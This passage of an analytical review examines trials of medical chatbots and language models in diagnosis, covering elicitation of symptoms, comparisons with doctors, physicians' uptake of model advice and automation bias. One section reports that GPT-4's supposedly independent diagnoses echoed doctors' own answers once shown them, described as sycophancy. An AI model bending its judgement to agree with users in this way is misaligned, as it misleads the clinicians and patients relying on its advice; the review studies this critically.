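| Version | What the model asks | When it lists possible diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Whatever it normally would | When it chooses to |
| Fixed canonical | A set list of history-taking questions | At the end |
| Flexible canonical | The same topics, skipping irrelevant ones | At the end |
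| Dynamic live | Questions of its own choice | After every reply |
| Dynamic final | Questions of its own choice | At the end |

Base represents an ordinary chatbot, with the user guiding the conversation. In the other four, the model leads the interview. It is instructed to ask at most two questions at a time and to aim for a list of five diagnoses within about six turns. The set questions are the ones medical students learn, such as when the symptoms began, how severe they are and what makes them better or worse. The dynamic live version is a variant of the Wayfinding AI that Sayres and colleagues developed.

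This design avoids the main problem with comparing an old chatbot with a new one. Both versions use the same model and participants are randomly assigned to one of them, so a difference in accuracy should come from the instructions. Breda and colleagues counted the model as right if its first five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported.

The two versions with set topics were right 75.6% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 71.4%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.155). All four did better than Base. Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.34% but don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. The four interviewing versions averaged about 73.5%, so Base scored about 46% if the gain is in percentage points and about 58% if it is relative.

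The reported significance level (p < 0.001) points to the first reading. Doctors checked 517 of the conversations. If a fifth of those came from Base, a Base score of 58% would give a p-value of about 0.002, which is too high, while 46% would give one well below 0.001. The gain is therefore probably 27 percentage points, which is large for a change of instructions.

Some of those points may have little to do with asking questions. The interviewing versions were instructed to finish with five diagnoses. Base was not, and some of its conversations ended without a list. When selecting cases for the doctors, the researchers favoured conversations that ended in a list. This reduces the problem, but a Base list could still be shorter or vaguer than the others. The same objection applies to the Oxford trial, where a longer list was also more likely to contain a match. Two of the interviewing versions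 also gave the model the role of "primary care physician and expert diagnostician", which might have changed how it reasoned as well as what it asked.

### Asking a question and getting an answer

Base did ask questions. In one conversation that the doctors rated as poor, the user's first message was only "Fatigue". The model replied with four bullet points of questions, and the user answered "Headache". The model sent five more, and the user wrote that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily activities. The model then stopped asking questions, listed broad causes from anaemia to stress, and recommended seeing a professional. The participant's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid, and the model's list included "Thyroid disorders" among a dozen or so other possibilities.

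Breda and colleagues do not say which version this was, but it was almost certainly Base, because the long batches of questions break the two-question limit in the other four sets of instructions. The failure is at S in the chain, since too few facts reached the model. Both sides contributed, as the user answered hardly any of the questions and the model asked so many at once that a tired person might well have ignored most of them. Ramesh and colleagues also saw participants struggle when a model asked many questions at once. Some of the benefit of the interviewing versions may therefore come from asking fewer questions at a time and continuing to ask for longer.

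Choosing the questions cleverly seems to matter less. A fixed list of questions did at least as well as a model free to ask anything, and a second study by the same team had no live conversation at all. In early 2025, 1,509 people from a general survey panel described a recent illness on a form in their own words, then answered set questions. The team laid out their answers as a chat and had the model diagnose from that. The model's list of diagnoses contained the reported one 77.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the 1,228 Fitbit users across all five versions.

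The form had an advantage, because everyone who filled it in already had a diagnosis and may have remembered the symptoms that fitted it. The ranking of the two groups is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 75.2% for the panel and 80.0% for the Fitbit users. Still, on either set of figures, the results from a plain questionnaire were close to those from a conversation. If other studies confirm this, much of the problem of getting symptoms from users has a simple solution that doesn't require a better model.

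### What doctors found in the same conversations

In the second part of the study, three family doctors worked from the transcripts, as in the comparison described at the start. For each of the 517 cases, two of them independently read the conversation with the model's diagnoses blacked out and wrote their own list of five. They could not look anything up. The third doctor then ranked the two doctors' lists and the model's without knowing who had written which, and afterwards marked whether each contained the diagnosis the participant had reported.

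The model's list came first in 53.3% of cases, according to *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), a shorter account of the study for Google's research site. If the lists had been equally good, it would have come first in a third. The model was also more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.47. That ratio uses only the cases where the model's list or the doctor's, but not both, contained the reported diagnosis, so it does not mean that the model was two and a half times as accurate. The model's list had the diagnosis in about 71% of those cases.

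The model did better than the doctors with all five versions, including Base. If brittleness were the main problem, the doctors should have found diagnoses that the model overlooked in these informal, often incomplete messages. So the model's poor score with Base can't be because it missed what a doctor would have seen in the same text. Base's short lists can't fully explain the score either, because the doctors wrote lists of five for those conversations and still did worse. More likely, the conversations often lacked the decisive facts.

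The doctors also rated their confidence in their own lists. They and the model were about equally accurate when the doctors were confident, but the model was clearly more accurate when they were neutral or unsure. Breda and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model works well with limited information. They also mention that the model may have learned how common each illness is and filled its list with the most common ones. Five guesses based on frequency will often include the right answer when most people have ordinary complaints.

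Guessing by frequency raises the average score, but it would be least reliable for someone with a rare emergency. Most headaches are harmless, so a list of the five most likely causes could leave out a brain haemorrhage unless the patient mentioned that the headache started suddenly. Guessing by frequency probably doesn't fully explain the model's lead, however, because the model was also ahead in the conversations that the doctors thought contained enough information for a sound diagnosis.

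The doctors had to work from someone else's interview, a disadvantage that Breda and Sunshine acknowledge. A doctor who suspected a thyroid problem could not ask the tired patient about weight gain or feeling cold. The three resident physicians who questioned simulated patients themselves did considerably better than the models they were compared with. No clinician in the Google study carried out a consultation from end to end, so the paper's conclusion that SymptomAI's "end-to-end" performance is superior to that of board-certified clinicians goes too far. The comparison does support the claim that the model could interpret a patient's own words at least as well as the study's three doctors.

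### Better models, same conversations

Breda and colleagues also gave the conversations and questionnaires, 2,737 in all, to later Gemini models, which were only slightly more accurate than the original. Every model received the same facts in the same messages, so this test isolates the model's effect better than OpenAI's defence of newer models, discussed earlier. If weak judgement had been the main obstacle, better models should have been much more accurate. The test can't show whether the newer models would have asked better questions, since the interviews were already over.

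Errors in the reported diagnoses could also cap all the models' scores at the same level. If a participant misunderstood the doctor, or the doctor was wrong, a model that gave the true diagnosis would have scored zero. The paper cites an estimate that 10 to 15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error.

The same errors affect the comparison with written cases. Gemini's first five suggestions contained the right diagnosis for 91.5% of a set of 50 vignettes written to test symptom checkers, and for 72.6% of the Fitbit users. If 10 to 15% of the users' reported diagnoses were wrong, and the model never matched a wrong one, a model with a true accuracy of 91.5% would score only 78 to 82%. Wrong diagnoses could therefore account for half or more of the 19-point fall, without any contribution from missing facts or brittleness. The users' illnesses may also have been harder to diagnose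 than those in the vignettes.

A chat can't provide some of the facts needed for a diagnosis. The model did best on mental health (89.6%) and on urinary and reproductive complaints (86.0%), where a description of the symptoms often provides much of the information needed. Among the larger categories, it did worst on hormonal, metabolic and kidney disease (60.0%) and digestive disease (60.9%). Doctors confirm many of those illnesses with blood tests or scans, so even a perfect interview wouldn't give the model enough information to be sure of them.

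### Who is missing from the scores

About 40,000 people enrolled, 35% of them completed a conversation, and 9% of those later reported a usable diagnosis. Breda and colleagues compared the people who reported one with the rest and found only small differences in age, sex, weight and type of illness, although women made up 77% of those who reported a diagnosis and 68% overall.

Those checks do not cover the most worrying kind of selection, which is uneven dropout. Random assignment makes the five groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar if more people quit one version than another. Someone who is impatient or confused may give up on a six-turn interview but finish a short exchange with Base. The users who completed the interviewing versions would then be more diligent on average, and would have described their symptoms better with any version.

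The team also removed conversations in which the user wrote fewer than ten words or which another Gemini model judged impossible to assess. These are the worst failures of elicitation, so the remaining scores are probably too high for all versions. If Base had more of these conversations, as one would expect, removing them made it look better, and the true benefit of interviewing is larger than 27 points. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the paper's checks don't show which is stronger.

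The timing of doctor visits is another difficulty. Some participants had already seen a doctor when they opened the chat, and the paper acknowledges that people with years of chronic illness may have described it in an informed way. In the canonical versions, a set question about existing medical conditions could even have prompted them to name the diagnosis. The dynamic versions had no such set question and scored nearly as high, so this is unlikely to explain much of the gain. Participants who saw a doctor later had already read the chatbot's list, which might have influenced what they told the doctor or how they remembered the diagnosis.

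The study has one check that does not rely on anyone's report. Among 1,546 people whom the model labelled as having a respiratory infection, Fitbit devices had recorded changes in heart rate and sleep in the days before the chat. These changes are reassuring about the group, but they can't confirm an individual diagnosis, and many infections would produce similar ones.

Every author worked at Google, which also makes the model and the app, but random assignment and blinded rankings limit how much this could affect the results. The team is releasing the de-identified conversations and the doctors' ratings to qualified researchers, who could identify and count the facts missing from the Base conversations. That would be the most direct test of the interaction explanation.

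### What the user does with a list of five

All the accuracy scores in SymptomAI describe the model's list. They measure S and M together, and the comparison with doctors helps separate them. The scores do not measure U, because nobody recorded which diagnosis the user believed or whether the user then sought the right level of care.

Breda and colleagues attribute the low score of users in the Oxford trial largely to lay people giving incomplete or misrepresented information. But SymptomAI's 72.6% should be compared with the 69% of Oxford conversations in which the model named a relevant condition, not with the 34% of users' answers that included one. A better interview could help the model name the right condition in more conversations and still leave users as unsure as before about which suggestion to believe.

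The model put the reported diagnosis first in 43.2% of cases and in the first five in 72.6%. A user who always believed the top suggestion would therefore be right 43% of the time, and would sometimes miss a correct diagnosis lower in the list. Someone who knew their own body and history well might do better, and someone who picked the most frightening suggestion would probably do worse.

The study also cannot measure under-triage. Someone the chatbot wrongly reassured might never see a doctor, and would then have no diagnosis to report and be missing from the accuracy figures.

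Researchers can track what real patients do after receiving advice. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises work by Cotte and colleagues on an AI symptom-assessment platform. They studied how patients' intentions changed after using the platform and what care those patients sought. They found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of services, which are outcomes at U. However, the platform is a self-assessment tool, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that gives advice in free-flowing text.

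### Preparing for an appointment

Google has also tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's visit. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 adults in the United States held 866 conversations about a real upcoming visit. The study compared three versions of the chatbot, which, as in SymptomAI, used the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) with different instructions. The control version was told little more than to stay on health topics, give no diagnoses and keep a running summary. The other two gathered background, explained what to expect and built a list of questions for the doctor. The researchers combined these two versions for the main analysis.

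| | Control | Structured preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated it suited to the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Participant felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Participant felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

The clinicians' ratings are evidence about S and M, since the chatbot had to learn about the patient and then produce something suitable, but the clinicians did not check a diagnosis against an outcome. The participants' ratings measure confidence, which might affect whether someone later raises a point with the doctor, but they do not measure uptake. The two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated, which is another reason not to use satisfaction as a substitute for accuracy.

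Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 started a conversation. After exclusions for empty chats, other topics and ineligible participants, half of those who had started with the structured versions remained, compared with 42% of those who had started with the control. The clinicians rated only completed sessions. These losses make the percentages less reliable than a randomised design would suggest, although the structured versions' consistent advantage across several measures supports structured preparation.

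The study's closest measure to U was a survey after 14 days, which asked people who had seen a doctor whether they had used the suggested topics. It produced responses for 95 conversations, only 22 of them from the control group. With so few responses, a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

### When a doctor reads the result

Another approach is to send the chatbot's findings to a doctor, so the patient doesn't have to judge them alone. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this at two hospitals in western China with a chatbot called PreA. It interviewed patients by voice or text on a mobile phone and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. The report included a history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

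The team analysed 2,069 participants in three groups of almost equal size. One group used PreA alone, another used it with a medical assistant present, and the third went straight to the specialist. About a fifth of the participants were relatives or other carers answering for the patient.

The assistants made no detectable difference. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for people who had used PreA alone and 3.17 minutes for those who had help (p = 0.17), compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA. Patients in both PreA groups spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot and gave similar ratings of how easy it was to communicate with the specialist. The reports were also of similar quality.

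This is only weak evidence against interaction failure. Extra human help should have improved a poor exchange, but the assistants mainly offered technical support, such as explaining that the app worked like WeChat, a messaging service that the hospitals already used. The result suggests that patients could operate the chatbot by themselves, but it provides much less evidence about whether they knew which symptoms to mention. PreA also asked the questions, so it took over the task that users in the Oxford trial found hardest. A better test would be to have an assistant help patients describe their symptoms to a user-guided chatbot.

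None of the trial's three main outcomes measures a link in the chain. A shorter consultation may mean that the doctor already had the facts or relied too readily on the report. Doctors also spent slightly longer reading the PreA reports, which cut the time saved from 1.3 minutes to about 1.1. Patients knew which group they were in when they rated ease of communication. Specialists rated the PreA reports far more useful than the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

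A secondary analysis comes closer to S and M. Reviewers compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes and found that the two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in under 6%. The specialist's notes were blank in the remaining cases, so agreement was above 90% where a comparison was possible. However, the specialists had read PreA's suggestions before they saw the patient, so their diagnoses are not an independent check. Tao and colleagues did find no systematic difference between notes written with and without PreA, which is evidence against wholesale copying.

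The trial also doesn't show that the interview alone produced the benefits. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of chatbots that question patients before a visit, points out that the reports contained diagnoses and tests as well as histories. Specialists might have saved time because PreA had gathered the right facts or because it had already suggested a diagnosis and tests.

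One of the team's preliminary experiments shows how easily a model can lose the ability to question patients well. The team trained a second version of PreA on recordings of real consultations at rural and urban clinics in China, then tested both versions on simulated patients. The retrained version left out parts of the history that guidelines recommend, and in 30% of cases it failed to give a diagnosis when one was needed. It had learned the shortcuts that hurried doctors take. Training on more realistic conversations made the model worse at both S and M.

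### A supervised chatbot in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) was a smaller trial of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, with real patients. They chatted with AMIE by text before an urgent visit to a primary care clinic. A supervisor watched, and the patient's doctor received a summary and the full transcript. Schaekermann (2026) announced the study's publication in The Lancet in October, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

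The supervising physicians stopped none of the 98 conversations on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The absence of stops is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 3%, which would affect many people in a service with millions of users. The corrections also mean that a few patients received better advice than the chatbot alone would have given.

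AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. As in SymptomAI, these figures measure S and M together. AMIE's higher score does not show that it interviews patients better, because the two studies differed in their patients, model and method of establishing the diagnosis. The doctors had also read AMIE's summary before making their own assessment. Reviewers judged AMIE's and the doctors' management plans to be similar in overall quality, but the doctors' plans were more practical and took better account of cost.

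The clinic study shows that a model-led interview can work with real patients when a physician is watching. Because it had no comparison group, it couldn't measure how much the interview improved on an ordinary chat or on the doctor's usual questions. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger, randomised study with patients who see their doctors remotely, which could provide that comparison.

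## Trials in which doctors consult the model

Members of the public may leave out a decisive fact because they don't know it matters, or pass over the right suggestion because they can't judge it. Doctors know which findings matter and are trained to judge the model's answers, so if doctors who consult a model still do worse than the model alone, users' lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation for the gap.

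In most of these trials, the doctor reads a written case that contains all the facts. Whether enough facts reach the model (S) therefore depends only on how much of the case the doctor passes on. Any other loss must come from the model's judgement (M) or the doctor's uptake of its advice (U).

### Access to GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report the best-known early result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 US physicians, about half of them still in specialist training, to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could also use their normal references. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, which came from real patients and had never been published. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

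The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The comparison with the model alone was somewhat unfair to the doctors. The researchers had refined the model's prompt over several rounds and gave it the whole case, whereas the doctors wrote their own prompts. A doctor who asked a narrow question gave the model fewer facts, so some of the loss may have been at S. A doctor who judged the case correctly but wrote brief notes would also have lost points, because 12 of the 19 points for each case were for findings for and against the three diagnoses and only 4 were for the final diagnosis and next steps.

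Later trials have mostly been more favourable. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 points on cases about managing patients, though the physicians took about two minutes longer per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, cite two meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with a model did better on average than doctors alone. The size of the benefit varied widely, and many of the underlying studies were at risk of bias.

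### The same cases with a different procedure

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh's six cases and scoring with 70 doctors. They again used GPT-4, but gave it instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on every diagnosis.

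Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references. With the model, they scored 82% when they answered before seeing its analysis and 85% when they saw its analysis first. GPT-4 alone scored a median of about 90%, no better than in the earlier trial, so Everett and colleagues attribute the doctors' improvement to the new procedure.

That is plausible, but the procedure affected more than uptake. A facilitator showed every participant how to paste the whole case into the chat, which removed most of the loss at S. The doctors were also more used to such tools, as 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial. The same doctors scored 75% on their first attempt and 82% later, so part of their gain may have come from looking at the case twice.

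The trial also showed that the doctor's diagnoses influenced the model's, even though the team had instructed the model to complete its own analysis first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model had seen only the case, and in 48% when the doctor had also pasted in their own answers. An earlier account of the trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), relates this influence to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

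Both explanations partly account for this result. The model was brittle, because its answer changed even though the clinical facts were the same. But the answer changed because the user gave an opinion first, which is part of the interaction. Members of the public may well trigger the same fault when they ask whether stress could be the cause, as some users in the Oxford trial did.

### Advice that doctors only have to read

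Doctors in a French-led trial did not converse with the model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. One group answered alone, while the other answered, read suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answers.

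Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without the suggestions and 57.5% with them. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Nobody had to describe the case or ask a question, so poor elicitation can't explain why the assisted doctors scored about 20 points lower than the model.

Doctors corrected their answer in 85 (48%) of the 178 instances where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Bentegeac and colleagues call the rest "a failure of uptake". They also report that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to include every answer that was right at first, even those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so this figure may overstate how well doctors resisted bad advice.

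Getting clinicians to use a model's advice is also a problem when they treat real patients. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics worked with or without a language model built into the patient record. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The model read their notes during the consultation and raised alerts without being asked.

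An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. With few failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, so it can't show whether patients would have done better if clinicians had followed more of the alerts. But reviewers more often found the diagnoses and treatment plans in the assisted group's notes appropriate.

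### How often the model's own advice could do serious harm

Following a model's advice more often is only desirable if the advice is good. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded in 2026) measured how often following a model's advice could seriously harm a patient. Its 100 cases were based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a nine-point scale of appropriateness. A model could err by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters of the case agreed.

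The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. The best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%, with the search-based tools having the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Models recommended harmful actions less often. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with other drugs beforehand. Both models were given the same facts, so Gemini's error was at M.

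The omission figures need more caution. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the reply as a complete plan, not how many patients would come to harm.

The benchmark also tests for brittleness. Specialists approved ten variants of each case, with changes such as an extra item of medical history that should not affect the recommendations. Every model scored lower on the variants. However, the chart for this result plots each model's worst score against the number of variants, and the worst of several attempts will be lower than a single attempt even if the differences are random. The drop could therefore reflect random variation, which is also bad for patients, rather than models being misled by irrelevant details.

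### Doctors with a GPT-5.4 assistant

In April 2026 the same team ran a randomised trial with 101 fully qualified generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with ordinary resources and no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors and the models worked from nearly identical instructions, so the comparison between them is fairer than in Goh's trial.

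Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored below the best models working alone. They made little use of the assistant, averaging 1.8 exchanges in the cases where they used it. Those who sent more messages did not score higher. The chat logs contained many sound recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how the doctors would have scored if they had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and the assistant's advice in those chats.

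This is possible because the doctors and the assistant missed different things. Suppose a patient needs ten actions. The doctor lists five of them, the assistant lists seven, and four appear on both lists, so together they cover eight. The assistant's advice also includes mistakes, and the scoring deducts points for those. The combined plan therefore scores higher only if the good additions outweigh the bad ones, as they did in this trial.

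No doctor worked this way, though. A combined plan is also longer, which helps when most severe errors are omissions, and doctors may have left out some advice because they considered it too obvious to write down. The calculation shows that useful advice was on the screen and did not reach the plan, but not that doctors should accept whatever a model recommends.

### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

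To find out whether doctors can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to record the doctor's answer before and after the advice and analyze separately the cases where the model was wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer given by CORA, an assistant running on the open model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

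Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they consulted CORA. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time (110 of 171). When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (31 of 48). The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again.

Both rates depended heavily on the citations:

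| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopts the right answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor keeps the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

A citation that looked supportive made doctors more likely to follow CORA's answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct.

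The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that the cited passage supported it. An experiment that varied the citations while keeping the answers fixed could show whether the citations themselves persuade doctors.

Whether doctors should trust the model more depends on how often it is right when the two disagree and exactly one of them is right. In the dermatology study, CORA was right in about 78 of every 100 such disagreements. The table compares this with a hypothetical model that is right in only 40. The "more trusting" doctors are 20 percentage points more likely to follow the model's advice, whether that advice is right or wrong.

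| Right answers after advice, per 100 disagreements | Model right in 78 | Model right in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor ignores the model | 22 | 60 |
| Doctor behaves as in the study | 64 | 64 |
| Doctor is more trusting | 76 | 60 |
| Doctor always follows the model | 78 | 40 |

For example, the 76 comes from doctors adopting 84.3% of 78 correct suggestions and rejecting 44.6% of 22 wrong ones. Extra trust adds 12 correct answers with the first model and loses 4 with the second. It helps on average only if the model is right in more than half of the disagreements.

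A model can be accurate overall and still fail this condition. If a specialist is right 95% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the model will be wrong in about two-thirds of their disagreements. If the same model disagreed with someone who is usually wrong when working alone, it would be right most of the time. Average accuracy also counts every error equally, but one missed emergency may outweigh many small improvements.

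A doctor who agrees with a model's wrong suggestion may not have been influenced by it, since doctors and models can make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice while an assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors saw its possible diagnoses and suggested questions in only some of them.

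The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations when the assistant was visible, compared with 62.3% when it was hidden. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The 17-point difference suggests that bad advice misled some doctors, though it could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Because doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, misplaced trust probably doesn't explain all of the 55.8%.

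Training doctors to use language models does not seem to solve the problem. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors in Pakistan took a course on the models' uses and limits. Bentegeac and colleagues report that those who then had access to a model scored 71.4%, and those without scored 42.6%. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't isolate its effect. A later trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave some trained doctors advice with deliberate errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the errors misled them despite their training.

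In the dermatology study, doctors gave 128 wrong final answers after seeing CORA's advice. CORA was right in 67 of these cases. In 61 of them, the doctor was wrong at first and did not adopt CORA's answer, and in the other six, the doctor abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. CORA was wrong in the remaining 61 cases. It led the doctor away from a right answer in 17 of these, and in the other 44 the doctor had been wrong from the start.

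In about half of the remaining errors, therefore, doctors failed to adopt the model's correct advice, even though they were trained to judge it. The other half involve a mistake by the model. The questions were tidy exam items, so these mistakes are not evidence of brittleness, but a smoother conversation would not have prevented them either. If CORA had always been right and doctors had adopted its corrections at the same rate, about 83 errors would have remained, compared with 44 if doctors had judged CORA's actual advice perfectly.

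## What each explanation implies for claims of general robustness

Earlier medical software was usually built to do only one thing, such as rank a fixed list of diagnoses. Supporters of general-purpose language models make the larger claim that these models keep working near the limits of what they were built for, when the illness is unusual, the message is muddled or some of the facts are missing. If model brittleness explains why chatbots do worse with real users than on written cases, that claim is false. If failed interaction explains it, the claim may be true of the model but of little use to the user.

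### General models and specialised tools

The most disputed evidence for the claim appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2026. In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools made for doctors. They used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 single messages from HealthBench, and 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had typed into the group's own GPT system. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the hospital questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

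| | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Hospital questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did better on all three tests, though on MedQA Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions.

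The researchers added the hospital questions after one of the journal's reviewers objected to the first version of the study. The reviewer said that the general models might have seen both public tests in training, and that an OpenAI model was marking an OpenAI test on which another OpenAI model did well. The reviewer also thought that single messages with free-text answers suited general models better than tools designed for looking things up. The hospital questions had never been public, so contamination can't explain the result on them. For HealthBench, the researchers replaced the single marker with a panel of three models, but these were the same three general models they were testing. They later agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence.

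The single-message objection still applies, because each system gave one answer to one question. The clinicians had also chosen to ask a GPT system these questions, so the sample may favour questions that general models handle well. Raters often disagreed on the exact score, but all 12 ranked the general models above the specialised tools.

OpenEvidence got its lowest rating for clarity. But of the 52 faults Vishwanath and colleagues counted in raters' comments on its low-scoring answers, 27 were incomplete clinical content or the omission of something critical to safety, and 13 were disorganised writing. These counts do not fit very well with the paper's suggestion that OpenEvidence's weakness "was communication, not knowledge".

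OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The researchers stand by the study and say they followed the disclosure rules. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

Other comparisons are more mixed. In *PsychiatryBench*, Google's medical model MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. It scored 82% on management plans and 88% on linked series of questions, while leading general models scored about 96%. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma outperformed much larger general models on medical images. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that such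 comparisons can't show whether medical training helps, because the models also differ in size, design and generation.

The rankings use scores averaged over ordinary questions, so none of them shows how the systems perform on unusual ones. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are also built on language models, as a second reviewer pointed out, so beating them does not show an advantage over older, narrower automation.

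An April 2026 study in Science by Brodeur and colleagues tested a model on 76 emergency department cases. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at initial triage in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. Its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This is good evidence that a model can cope with missing facts, although the study covered only reasoning from text.

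*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites contrary evidence from BRIDGE, a benchmark that tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday clinical documentation.

### Brittleness at the boundary

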